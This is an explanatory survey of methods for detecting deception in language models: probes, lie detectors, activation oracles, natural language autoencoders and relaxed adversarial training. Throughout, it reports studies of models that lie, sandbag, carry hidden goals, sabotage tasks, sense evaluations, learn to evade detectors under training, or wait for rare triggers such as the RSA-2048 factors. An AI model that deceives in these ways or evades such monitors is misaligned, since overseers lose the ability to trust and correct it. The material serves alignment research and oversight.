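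*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) considers four reasons why probes with near-perfect results might be fragile. Other signals may easily mask the deception signal, or the model may represent deception along several directions while the probe reads only one. The probe may have learned a property that merely accompanies deception, or its training examples may be too narrow. More varied examples would help most with the last problem, but they might not help a probe that has learned an accompanying property if the new examples share it.

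### Lies that the probes missed

The four other kinds of lie come from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether detectors work across different kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained several types of probe on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of paired truthful and deceptive answers. The table gives AUROCs for their standard linear probe at two depths in the network. The last column is for a probe that reads activations after a follow-up question, trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

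| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same kind of lie, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

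In the bottom row, the probe nearly always gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Kretschmar and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.12 on this test for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, so the reversal occurs in more than one model. The last column shows that the activations contained enough information to distinguish lies from honest answers, but the probe had learned the wrong distinction. One possible reason is that an honest answer here reveals dangerous knowledge, while the lie resembles a safe refusal. A probe that had partly learned to recognise harmful content would then give the honest answer the higher deception score.

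Training an entire model as a lie detector worked much less well on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled answers from several families of models, using 12 situations designed to provoke lies, and trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed around 0.70–0.75 on others. Detectors trained on other lies almost always missed sandbagging. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without special training when the researchers asked whether it had lied.

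Some of the labelled lies may not have been lies. In one situation, a model learned from examples that answers marked with a star were correct. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the computation that produced the justification had no information about the star's influence, the justification was false but the model was not concealing anything. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them with more information.

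A detector can also succeed by recognising something unrelated to honesty. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that a sandbagging detector caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when all the text came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. This detector used numerical summaries of the text instead of the model's activations, but the same problem can affect any probe whose honest and deceptive examples come from different sources.

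### A larger and more varied training set

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has tried to make probes more general by training them on much more data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes is false. They did not address whether the model intended to deceive.

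In most of these transcripts, the falsehood contradicts either a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, such as a tool's output, so the label is the same whichever model reads the transcript. A falsehood is called introspective when its label depends on the model. For example, "I have no hidden goal" can be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another.

Researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had a task from a user and secret instructions to carry out a second, harmful task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". This removes any part of the score that comes from the conversation and is the same for both answers.

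In the SHADE-Arena environments, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions but could not see its reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on one agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using Kimi K3. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data. Moustafa and colleagues had found no benefit from mixing types of lie, but they used only 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested on different lies, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Neither set of results shows how well probes would work against an agent that chose sabotage without being told to.

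Hollinsworth and colleagues then applied the probes to eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The task was to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the model did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the versions and above 0.8 for two more. For the last, which was trained to underperform in mathematics, it was 0.63. Showing that model an example of its own underperformance raised the AUROC to 0.93, and the researchers think the model may not have believed it had the goal until then. A simpler method, which used the probabilities the model assigned to admitting or denying a lie, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for their main probe.

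One of the eight models promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. When it denied having this goal to those customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies with a 2% false positive rate. When its instructions said that the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not "believe" that it has the goal. The denial would then be sincere, although the goal would remain in the weights and shape the next conversation with an enterprise customer. An auditor who questioned the model only in its free-tier role could therefore miss the goal even with a perfect lie detector.

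Such results depend on what these models believe, which is hard to establish. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) showed that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A probe that detects no lie in such a model may therefore be correct, and one that detects a lie may be picking up something else. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that earlier probes were ineffective on the hidden goals in that study, while the FIBS probes worked on most of the ones they tried.

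### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that works as well as Apollo's would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Let *p* be the share of replies that are deceptive, *t* the share of deceptive replies that the detector flags, and *f* the share of honest replies that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the detector catches 95% of deceptive replies, has a false positive rate of 1%, and checks a million replies, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. It flags 95 of the 100 deceptive replies and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 0.9% of its 10,094 flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of thousands of honest replies.

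The same detector is much more informative when there is already some reason for suspicion:

| Share of replies that are deceptive | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

When a probe screens everything a model produces, a flag should lead to another check, not to a conclusion about the model. Sending the flagged replies, about 1% of the total, to a slower and more expensive monitor may be worthwhile, since they would include 95% of the deceptive ones. The second check should work differently from the first, because two probes trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes.

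When researchers investigate a few replies they already have grounds to suspect, a flag from the probe is more likely to be correct, provided its error rates still apply. They may not, because an honest reply about fraud or sabotage is probably more likely than an ordinary chat to cause a false alarm. Several flags on similar replies also add less evidence than they appear to, since one misleading feature of the text could cause them all.

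A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that screening needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with falsified claims; at 2%, it caught 56.8%. The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed them. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but not whether Gemini represented the claims as false.

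Long tasks make false alarms even more common. If an honest agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of its tasks will trigger at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask more specifically about a "hidden side task" to limit false positives in their longer tests. They list false positives among the problems developers must still solve before using such probes in practice.

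### Rewarding a model for passing the detector

A good lie detector could also help make models honest if developers used it to decide which replies to reward. But this would reward any reply that doesn't trigger the detector, including lies it misses. Developers could also deliberately train a model to defeat the detector.

Cundy and Gleave studied which outcome occurs. They assumed that cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. Using correct labels for 5% of the data, they trained a linear probe on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The probe then decided which of the remaining replies got the expensive check. They assigned these values:

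- 2 for a lie that the detector misses
- 1 for a truthful reply
- −1 for a lie that the detector catches

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector can expect an average of

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This is less than the 1 it would get for telling the truth whenever *t* is above one third. In the experiment, catching half of all lies was not enough, even though it is above that threshold, because models could learn to tell the lies that the detector would miss. With a training method called GRPO, in which the model tries out its own replies and learns from their scores, more than 85% of replies were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its replies, while one trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in 8%.

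Another method, DPO, learns from a fixed set of paired replies and gives the model much less opportunity to discover what the detector misses. It kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. A third influence was the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour:

training score = reward − *β* × distance from the reference model

The distance is KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different replies have changed. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a large *β* brought deception close to zero. With *β* below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that the detector missed. The penalty helps only if the reference model is mostly honest, so it can't make an initially deceptive model honest.

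Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, and keeping the model close to an honest reference. It is uncertain whether developers of the largest models could meet these conditions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a later FAR.AI study of models with up to 405 billion parameters, found that larger models yield stronger detectors. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, and note that developers tend to use smaller values of *β* when training reasoning models. Their detector read the original model's activations throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about a detector that reads a model while training changes it.

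In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI argues that under ordinary training, evading probes should be harder for a model than evading monitors that read its text, because its abilities depend on its existing representations and training puts less direct pressure on activations than on outputs. Even so, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found evasion in models trained on coding tasks where they could cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task. According to the summary by Mohammad Taufeeque, one of the researchers, strong KL regularisation combined with a penalty from the detector could suppress this evasion.

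If a deception detector raises fewer alarms during training, the model may have become more honest or may have learned to evade the detector, as in Hubinger's example of the gold coins. Cundy and Gleave therefore also advise keeping a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

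## Training a second model to describe activations in words

A probe is trained to detect one thing that researchers choose in advance, whereas the reporter in the SmartVault problem would answer any question about what another model represents. Since 2024, researchers have built working versions of this reporter by training one language model to answer in ordinary English when given another's activations. These models have the same weakness as the imagined reporter because, like a human simulator, they may produce a fluent answer by guessing what is likely in the context instead of using the activations.

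### Questions and answers about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the approach in 2024 as LatentQA. To get training activations whose content they already knew, they gave a model a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations as it processed the prompt or the conversation that followed. Another language model wrote the control prompts, along with questions and answers about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They then trained a decoder, also a language model, to answer the questions correctly when given the activations. Earlier methods had inserted activations into a model without this training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such inputs were unlike anything the model had learned to process.

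LatentQA decoders had narrow training and narrow tests. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied data and tested them on tasks quite unlike their training. Their oracle answers a question in four steps:

1. Researchers run the target model on a text and record its activations *v* at one or more words.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle containing the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
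3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle processes the result through its remaining layers and writes an answer.

The third step scales each recorded activation to the length of the one already there:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

If *h* has a length of 10 and *v* a length of 50, *v* is scaled down to a length of 10 before it is added to *h*. The oracle can then take activations from different layers, or differences between activations, without a separate adjustment for each.

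Training compares the oracle's answers with known ones. About 64,000 of the million examples were LatentQA's questions about control prompts. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is positive. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. These examples need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text. Training took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model.

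### Models with secrets and planted traits

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues. Some hid what they had learned about the user's gender, some gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and others followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The researchers demanded the secret from the target model, which gave a harmless reply, and then asked the oracle one direct question about the target model's activations. They counted the oracle's answer as correct if it matched the known secret.

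The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also did better than the white-box methods on the gender task. It matched or beat the black-box methods on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third. The best black-box method was to supply an opening such as "The secret is". The oracle's main practical advantage was convenience, since people had tuned the other methods for each task.

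The oracle learned only from the original model's activations, before anyone had trained a secret into that model, so it could not have memorised the secrets. Guessing would also rarely find the secret word. The gender task is weaker evidence, because a random guess is right half the time. For an oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions, accuracy on that task also depended heavily on the learning rate, falling from 91% with the best rate to 65% with the second best.

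In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They mixed in enough ordinary chat that the models mostly behaved normally elsewhere. They gave the oracle the difference between the original and altered models' activations on an innocent request for a joke, and an AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to investigate what had changed. The agent's reports averaged 2 out of 5, which meant identifying the subject, such as finance, but not the aim of giving bad advice, which is much harder to recognise. An existing white-box method scored about the same, and black-box methods scored slightly lower.

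### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, so nobody can train them directly on the contents researchers know least about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic, proposed a method that needs no correct answers. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short written description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error:

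loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Training rewards the verbaliser more for descriptions that help the reconstructor recover the activation. Before this stage, both models learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Some early runs that skipped this step produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

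FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The preliminary summaries gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This provides a check that oracles lack, because a description unrelated to the activation would be useless for rebuilding it. But the score applies to the whole description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing a true one worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

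The two models could also score well by using a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

A more serious possibility is that descriptions mostly repeat the original text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor using only the last 12 words or word fragments of the text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs. A description could therefore score well while adding little to what a reader could get from the text. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, a description may identify the right activation without explaining it.

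Changing a description and observing the effect on the model gives stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the description at the line break, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

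Since the edit named the new rhyme, it might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This suggests that the description captured something the model used to choose a number, but the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes and did not appear in the public version of the model.

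### Reading or guessing

The main obstacle is that a description can be fluent and plausible but wrong. For a text about Korean history, an NLA's description included a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the texts, but they had no comparable way to score claims about the model's internal reasoning.

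Another problem with oracles is that the question itself suggests an answer. Karvonen and colleagues never trained their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often answered when they had little basis for an answer. Simply rewording the question changed the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own oracles by up to 10% in either direction.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text alone. The answer may be correct without reflecting the model's thoughts, so an auditor who already has the text learns nothing from it.

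#### Facts that are missing from the text

One control tests whether the decoder can report facts that the model has learned but the prompt doesn't contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced one such test, PersonaQA. Researchers train a model on invented biographies, give it only a person's name, and ask the decoder for that person's favourite food or sport. LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance. Activation oracles did somewhat better in a reconstruction of the test. They were right about 14% of the time on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

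The open models answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the information the models could provide. Some of that information may not have been in the activations yet, because a model that has processed only a name does not need to retrieve a favourite food. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset where researchers could train them.

#### Knowledge that the model can't report

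Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written, from either the text or an NLA's descriptions of the model's own activations. For nearly all of 32 wordings of the request, it did better with the descriptions, which makes this latent knowledge in a literal sense. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with that model would have learned little new from the descriptions.

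They also gave Qwen office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented the missing record without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations in these cases included phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts were flagged for fabrication only about 1% of the time. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

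#### Changing the model's internal state

Adding a concept to the activations without changing the text should not affect a description based only on the text. Bazzani and Mossing added 58 concepts, one at a time, to Qwen's activations as it processed unrelated documents. NLAs sometimes named the added concept and got better at this through most of their training, which guessing from the text can't explain.

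Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar approach for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nobody can directly observe this recognition, so the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. Steering Claude Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness made NLA descriptions mention tests more often, and steering away from it had the opposite effect. In all eleven evaluations they tried, making the test prompts more realistic either reduced these mentions or left them unchanged.

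They also compared tests with real use, flagging a conversation if any of 50 sampled descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. These results support using NLAs to compare situations, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. In an evaluation that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The small sample of words probably missed many of these passages, but even descriptions taken at words next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

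#### Why the model gave an answer

Knowing what a model has noticed is not enough to know its motive. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions, each with the correct option marked by a square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the marked wrong option, they asked again without the mark. The mark had misled Qwen if it now answered correctly, but not if it repeated the wrong answer. Another model had to use the NLA's description to tell which had happened.

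Performance on this task improved only early in training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. They cite a separate experiment by Karvonen, Ong and others, in which NLAs and several other ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. If so, activations would be seriously limited as a way to detect deceptive alignment.

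#### A verbaliser that already knows the secret

These controls don't address one possible explanation for one of the most impressive NLA results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective of doing whatever it believed the models that score its answers would reward. Haiku had learned about their supposed preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, from documents about a fictional Oxford study. An AI investigator with an NLA could discover this objective without seeing the training data, and sparse autoencoders didn't help. Some NLA descriptions named the Oxford study.

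But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained what the documents had taught. Given an activation about chocolate in an omelette, it might have supplied the connection to the study from its own weights. The result is still useful to an auditor, who only needs to find the objective, but it is weaker evidence that the activation contained that objective. A verbaliser trained on the original model would avoid this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs trained this way still reconstruct activations almost as well when the target model has had only light additional training.

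Training a verbaliser for longer doesn't reliably make it more faithful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved mathematics problems even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

### What can be put into words

Even a verbaliser that never guessed might be unable to describe some of what a model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of its internal contents a model can itself put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most of it proceeds automatically. The paper studies whether models have a similar division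 and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation *h* at one layer would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix *J* for each layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

Applying *J* to an activation and then running the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. A high score means the activation generally disposes the model to say that word, now or later. Each word also has a direction in activation space. An activation's J-space component, as the paper defines it, is the part that a few of these directions can reproduce. About 25 directions are meaningfully active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

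To find out what this small part does, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed the answer. They also asked it to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

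They repeated both experiments after splitting their representation of each concept into its J-space component and the remainder. The table shows how often the new item entered the model's five most likely replies in the naming task, and how often the new answer became the most likely one in the reasoning task:

| Part swapped | Naming an item | Reasoning through an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
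| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder made up about 93% of the representation in the naming task, but it had little effect except by changing the J-space later in the computation.

Other abilities hardly depended on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number did appear there, and swapping it changed the answer.

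A hidden plan might therefore leave readable traces if it requires the model to combine facts in an unfamiliar way. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the J-space of a model trained to write malicious code. Misbehaviour that has become routine might not leave such traces, even if it serves an aim the model acquired earlier in training.

A second model isn't strictly limited to describing what is in the J-space. The lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it misses some that take several words to express. Oracles and NLAs also receive the whole activation, including the parts outside the J-space. Qwen's descriptions of native language and historical period show that oracles and NLAs can sometimes express what the target model can't report. Nobody has yet established how much of the activation outside the J-space they can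 read.

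## Relaxed adversarial training: searching for descriptions of bad situations

Probes and verbalisers read a model while it processes a particular input, so they can miss an aim that the input doesn't trigger. Relaxed adversarial training instead searches for situations that would trigger it, including ones nobody can reproduce in a test. Christiano proposed the idea, and Hubinger worked it out in detail in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a theoretical analysis of what the method would need to work.

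### What counts as acceptable behaviour

No training method can stop a model from ever making a mistake. Christiano therefore wanted a guarantee only against a narrower class of serious failures. Behaviour that avoids them is "acceptable", and a good definition of acceptability has to meet two conditions:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, people can be happy with it.
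- Requiring the model always to behave acceptably doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

Suppose an AI manages a company's accounts. Underestimating a tax bill by honest mistake would be acceptable. Doing nothing would be too, although it would earn little reward. Secretly moving money into an account it controls would not. A definition that allowed the theft would fail the first condition, because a single theft could do lasting damage while barely changing the average reward. A definition that ruled out every accounting error would fail the second. Hubinger suggested that acceptability might include not deceiving people, accepting correction from them (corrigibility), or having no aims beyond the immediate task (myopia).

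Christiano distinguished two ways a model may fail in an unfamiliar situation. It may become erratic, or it may remain competent and use its abilities for the wrong goal. He was hopeful about such a guarantee because he thought competent failures were less likely, and that developers might be able to rule them out completely. He admitted that the line between the two is sometimes blurred. For example, a system might guess what a person wants and then search for the plan that best satisfies its guess. A small error in the guess could lead it to work very effectively against the person's real wishes.

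Developers could penalise unacceptable behaviour during ordinary training. Hubinger expected any safe system to include something like this, but it gives only a weak guarantee, which covers average behaviour in situations like those in training. A deceptively aligned model would avoid the penalty by behaving well until training ended.

### A trigger that nobody can build

Adversarial training adds an adversary, often a second model, that searches for inputs on which the first model fails. Training then penalises the first model for those failures. If the adversary eventually stops finding failures, the developers hope that none remain.

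Christiano's counterexample uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public challenge to factor large numbers. A small number such as 3,233 is easy to factor into 53 × 61, but when Hubinger wrote, nobody had published the factors of RSA-2048. A computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the two numbers.

A model might behave well unless its input contains those factors. An adversary could understand this rule perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers it, so training would never penalise the model. If somebody later published the factors and the deployed model read them, it would misbehave.

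The example is contrived, but any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce causes the same problem. Cotra gives a more realistic example, an undiscovered software vulnerability. Hubinger also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The adversary can prove that a triggering input exists for RSA-2048, but not for the Riemann hypothesis, which might be false or have no proof.

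### From inputs to descriptions

Christiano's solution was to make the adversary's task easier. It only has to supply a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges how the model would behave in a situation that fits this description. (Another way to help the adversary is to let it change the model's activations directly.)

Christiano wanted the set of allowed descriptions to satisfy two requirements. The adversary should be able to easily find a description on which the model would behave unacceptably, if one exists. A good model should also realistically be able to behave acceptably on every description in the set. The second requirement excludes a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because it assumes the failure that the overseer is supposed to look for, so no model could pass, however unlikely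 such inputs were.

Hubinger began by formalizing this proposal. Let *M* be the model and Amp(*M*) an amplified version of it, meaning a more capable system built from *M*. In the simplest case, Amp(*M*) is a person who can consult *M* while answering a question. Amp(*M*) acts as the adversary by naming a description on which *M* is particularly likely to act unacceptably. It then acts as the overseer by deciding whether *M* would act unacceptably on that description. The penalty is 1 if so and 0 otherwise.

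This version depends on somebody drawing up the list of allowed descriptions. It also treats a trigger that will probably occur next year in the same way as one that will almost certainly never occur. To fix both problems, Hubinger replaced the yes-or-no judgement with probabilities. Let *x* be a situation that the model meets in deployment, α a description that either fits *x* or doesn't, and *C* the event that *M* behaves unacceptably in *x*. He approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour as

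*P*(*C*) ≈ the largest value, over all α, of *P*(α fits *x*) × *P*(*C* | α fits *x*)

The first factor is the chance that a deployment situation fits the description. The second is the chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does. In training, the adversary proposes a description α′ and the overseer estimates both factors. Writing *P*ₘ for the overseer's estimates, the penalty is

penalty = *P*ₘ(α′ fits *x*) × *P*ₘ(*C* | α′ fits *x*)

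This penalty removes the need to ban descriptions that assume a failure. For "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", the second factor is close to 1 for every model, but the first factor is close to 0 for a good model, so the penalty is small.

Suppose one deployment situation in a million contains the factors of RSA-2048, and a model misbehaves in 90% of those situations and in no others:

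| Description | Chance that a situation fits | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a recipe | 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A situation that contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.9 in a million |
| Any situation at all | 1 | 0.9 in a million | 0.9 in a million |

The last two rows have the same product. As one reader of Hubinger's post pointed out, a description that fits everything makes the approximation exact, so an overseer that already knew all the probabilities would not need an adversary. In practice the overseer has to estimate them, and it knows what to look for inside the model if it is considering the factors of RSA-2048, whereas "any situation at all" gives it no particular reason to suspect anything. Another reason Hubinger gives for keeping the adversary is that developers can train it separately by rewarding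 it for descriptions that raise the overseer's estimate.

### Random failures and deliberate ones

To see how much developers could learn from good behaviour alone, Hubinger considers a model that fails at random. At each step, the model behaves acceptably with an unknown probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and *p* is the same in training and deployment. Before training, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The model then behaves acceptably for all *T* steps of training.

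This record makes high values of *p* more likely. The probability density for *p* becomes (*T* + 1)*p*ᵀ, and the chance of getting through *D* deployment steps without a failure is *p*ᴰ averaged over that density:

∫₀¹ *p*ᴰ (*T* + 1)*p*ᵀ d*p* = (*T* + 1) / (*T* + *D* + 1)

The chance of at least one failure is therefore

*D* / (*T* + *D* + 1)

| Training steps without a failure | Deployment steps | Chance of at least one failure |
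|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | about 91% |

A clean record is reassuring only if training is much longer than deployment, which Hubinger considers hard to achieve. He notes that the starting assumption about *p* is cautious, since developers might have reason to expect random failures to be rare. The risk is also lower if a single failure is recoverable. If real harm required two failures at any time during deployment, the 1% in the first row would fall to roughly 0.01%.

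All these figures assume that *p* is the same before and after deployment. A model that can distinguish training from deployment breaks this assumption, because it could behave acceptably with probability 1 in training and with a much lower probability afterwards. A million good steps in training would then be almost no evidence that the next step, in deployment, will be good. The difference between the two settings might be as simple as the date, and a deceptively aligned model would be searching for such differences.

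If it found none, it could still gamble by misbehaving at random. It would get caught in training if it misbehaved often, but might never misbehave in deployment if it did so very rarely. Hubinger calculated the best rate for a model that wants to misbehave at least once after training. At that rate, a model that gets through training misbehaves in deployment with probability *D*/(*T* + *D*), almost exactly the figure for accidental failures. Preventing even a hostile model from telling training and deployment apart would therefore be valuable. But the harm could still be worse than from an accidental failure, because the model might choose to gamble on the occasions that matter most.

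Two further cases are difficult for any overseer. In the first, a model behaves well only because it hasn't yet thought of doing otherwise, and it may become deceptive when it has more time or information. Hubinger calls this suboptimality alignment. An overseer could correctly find no hostile plan in such a model and still miss that it might form one later. In the second, the model contains its own predictor of what the overseer would find unacceptable. It could use this predictor to behave well, or to misbehave when the overseer won't notice.

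### Can a model oversee itself?

The adversary and the overseer are both built from *M*, so a fault in *M* could affect them too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. If *M* is hiding an aim, the person who consults *M* to help judge it may get misleading advice.

He offers several ways to limit the danger. People can take a large part in the oversight, at least early on, so that the amplified system is both more capable and better aligned than the model alone. The method also only has to work on models that training could produce, so an overseer that a thoroughly deceptive model could fool is good enough if training never produces one.

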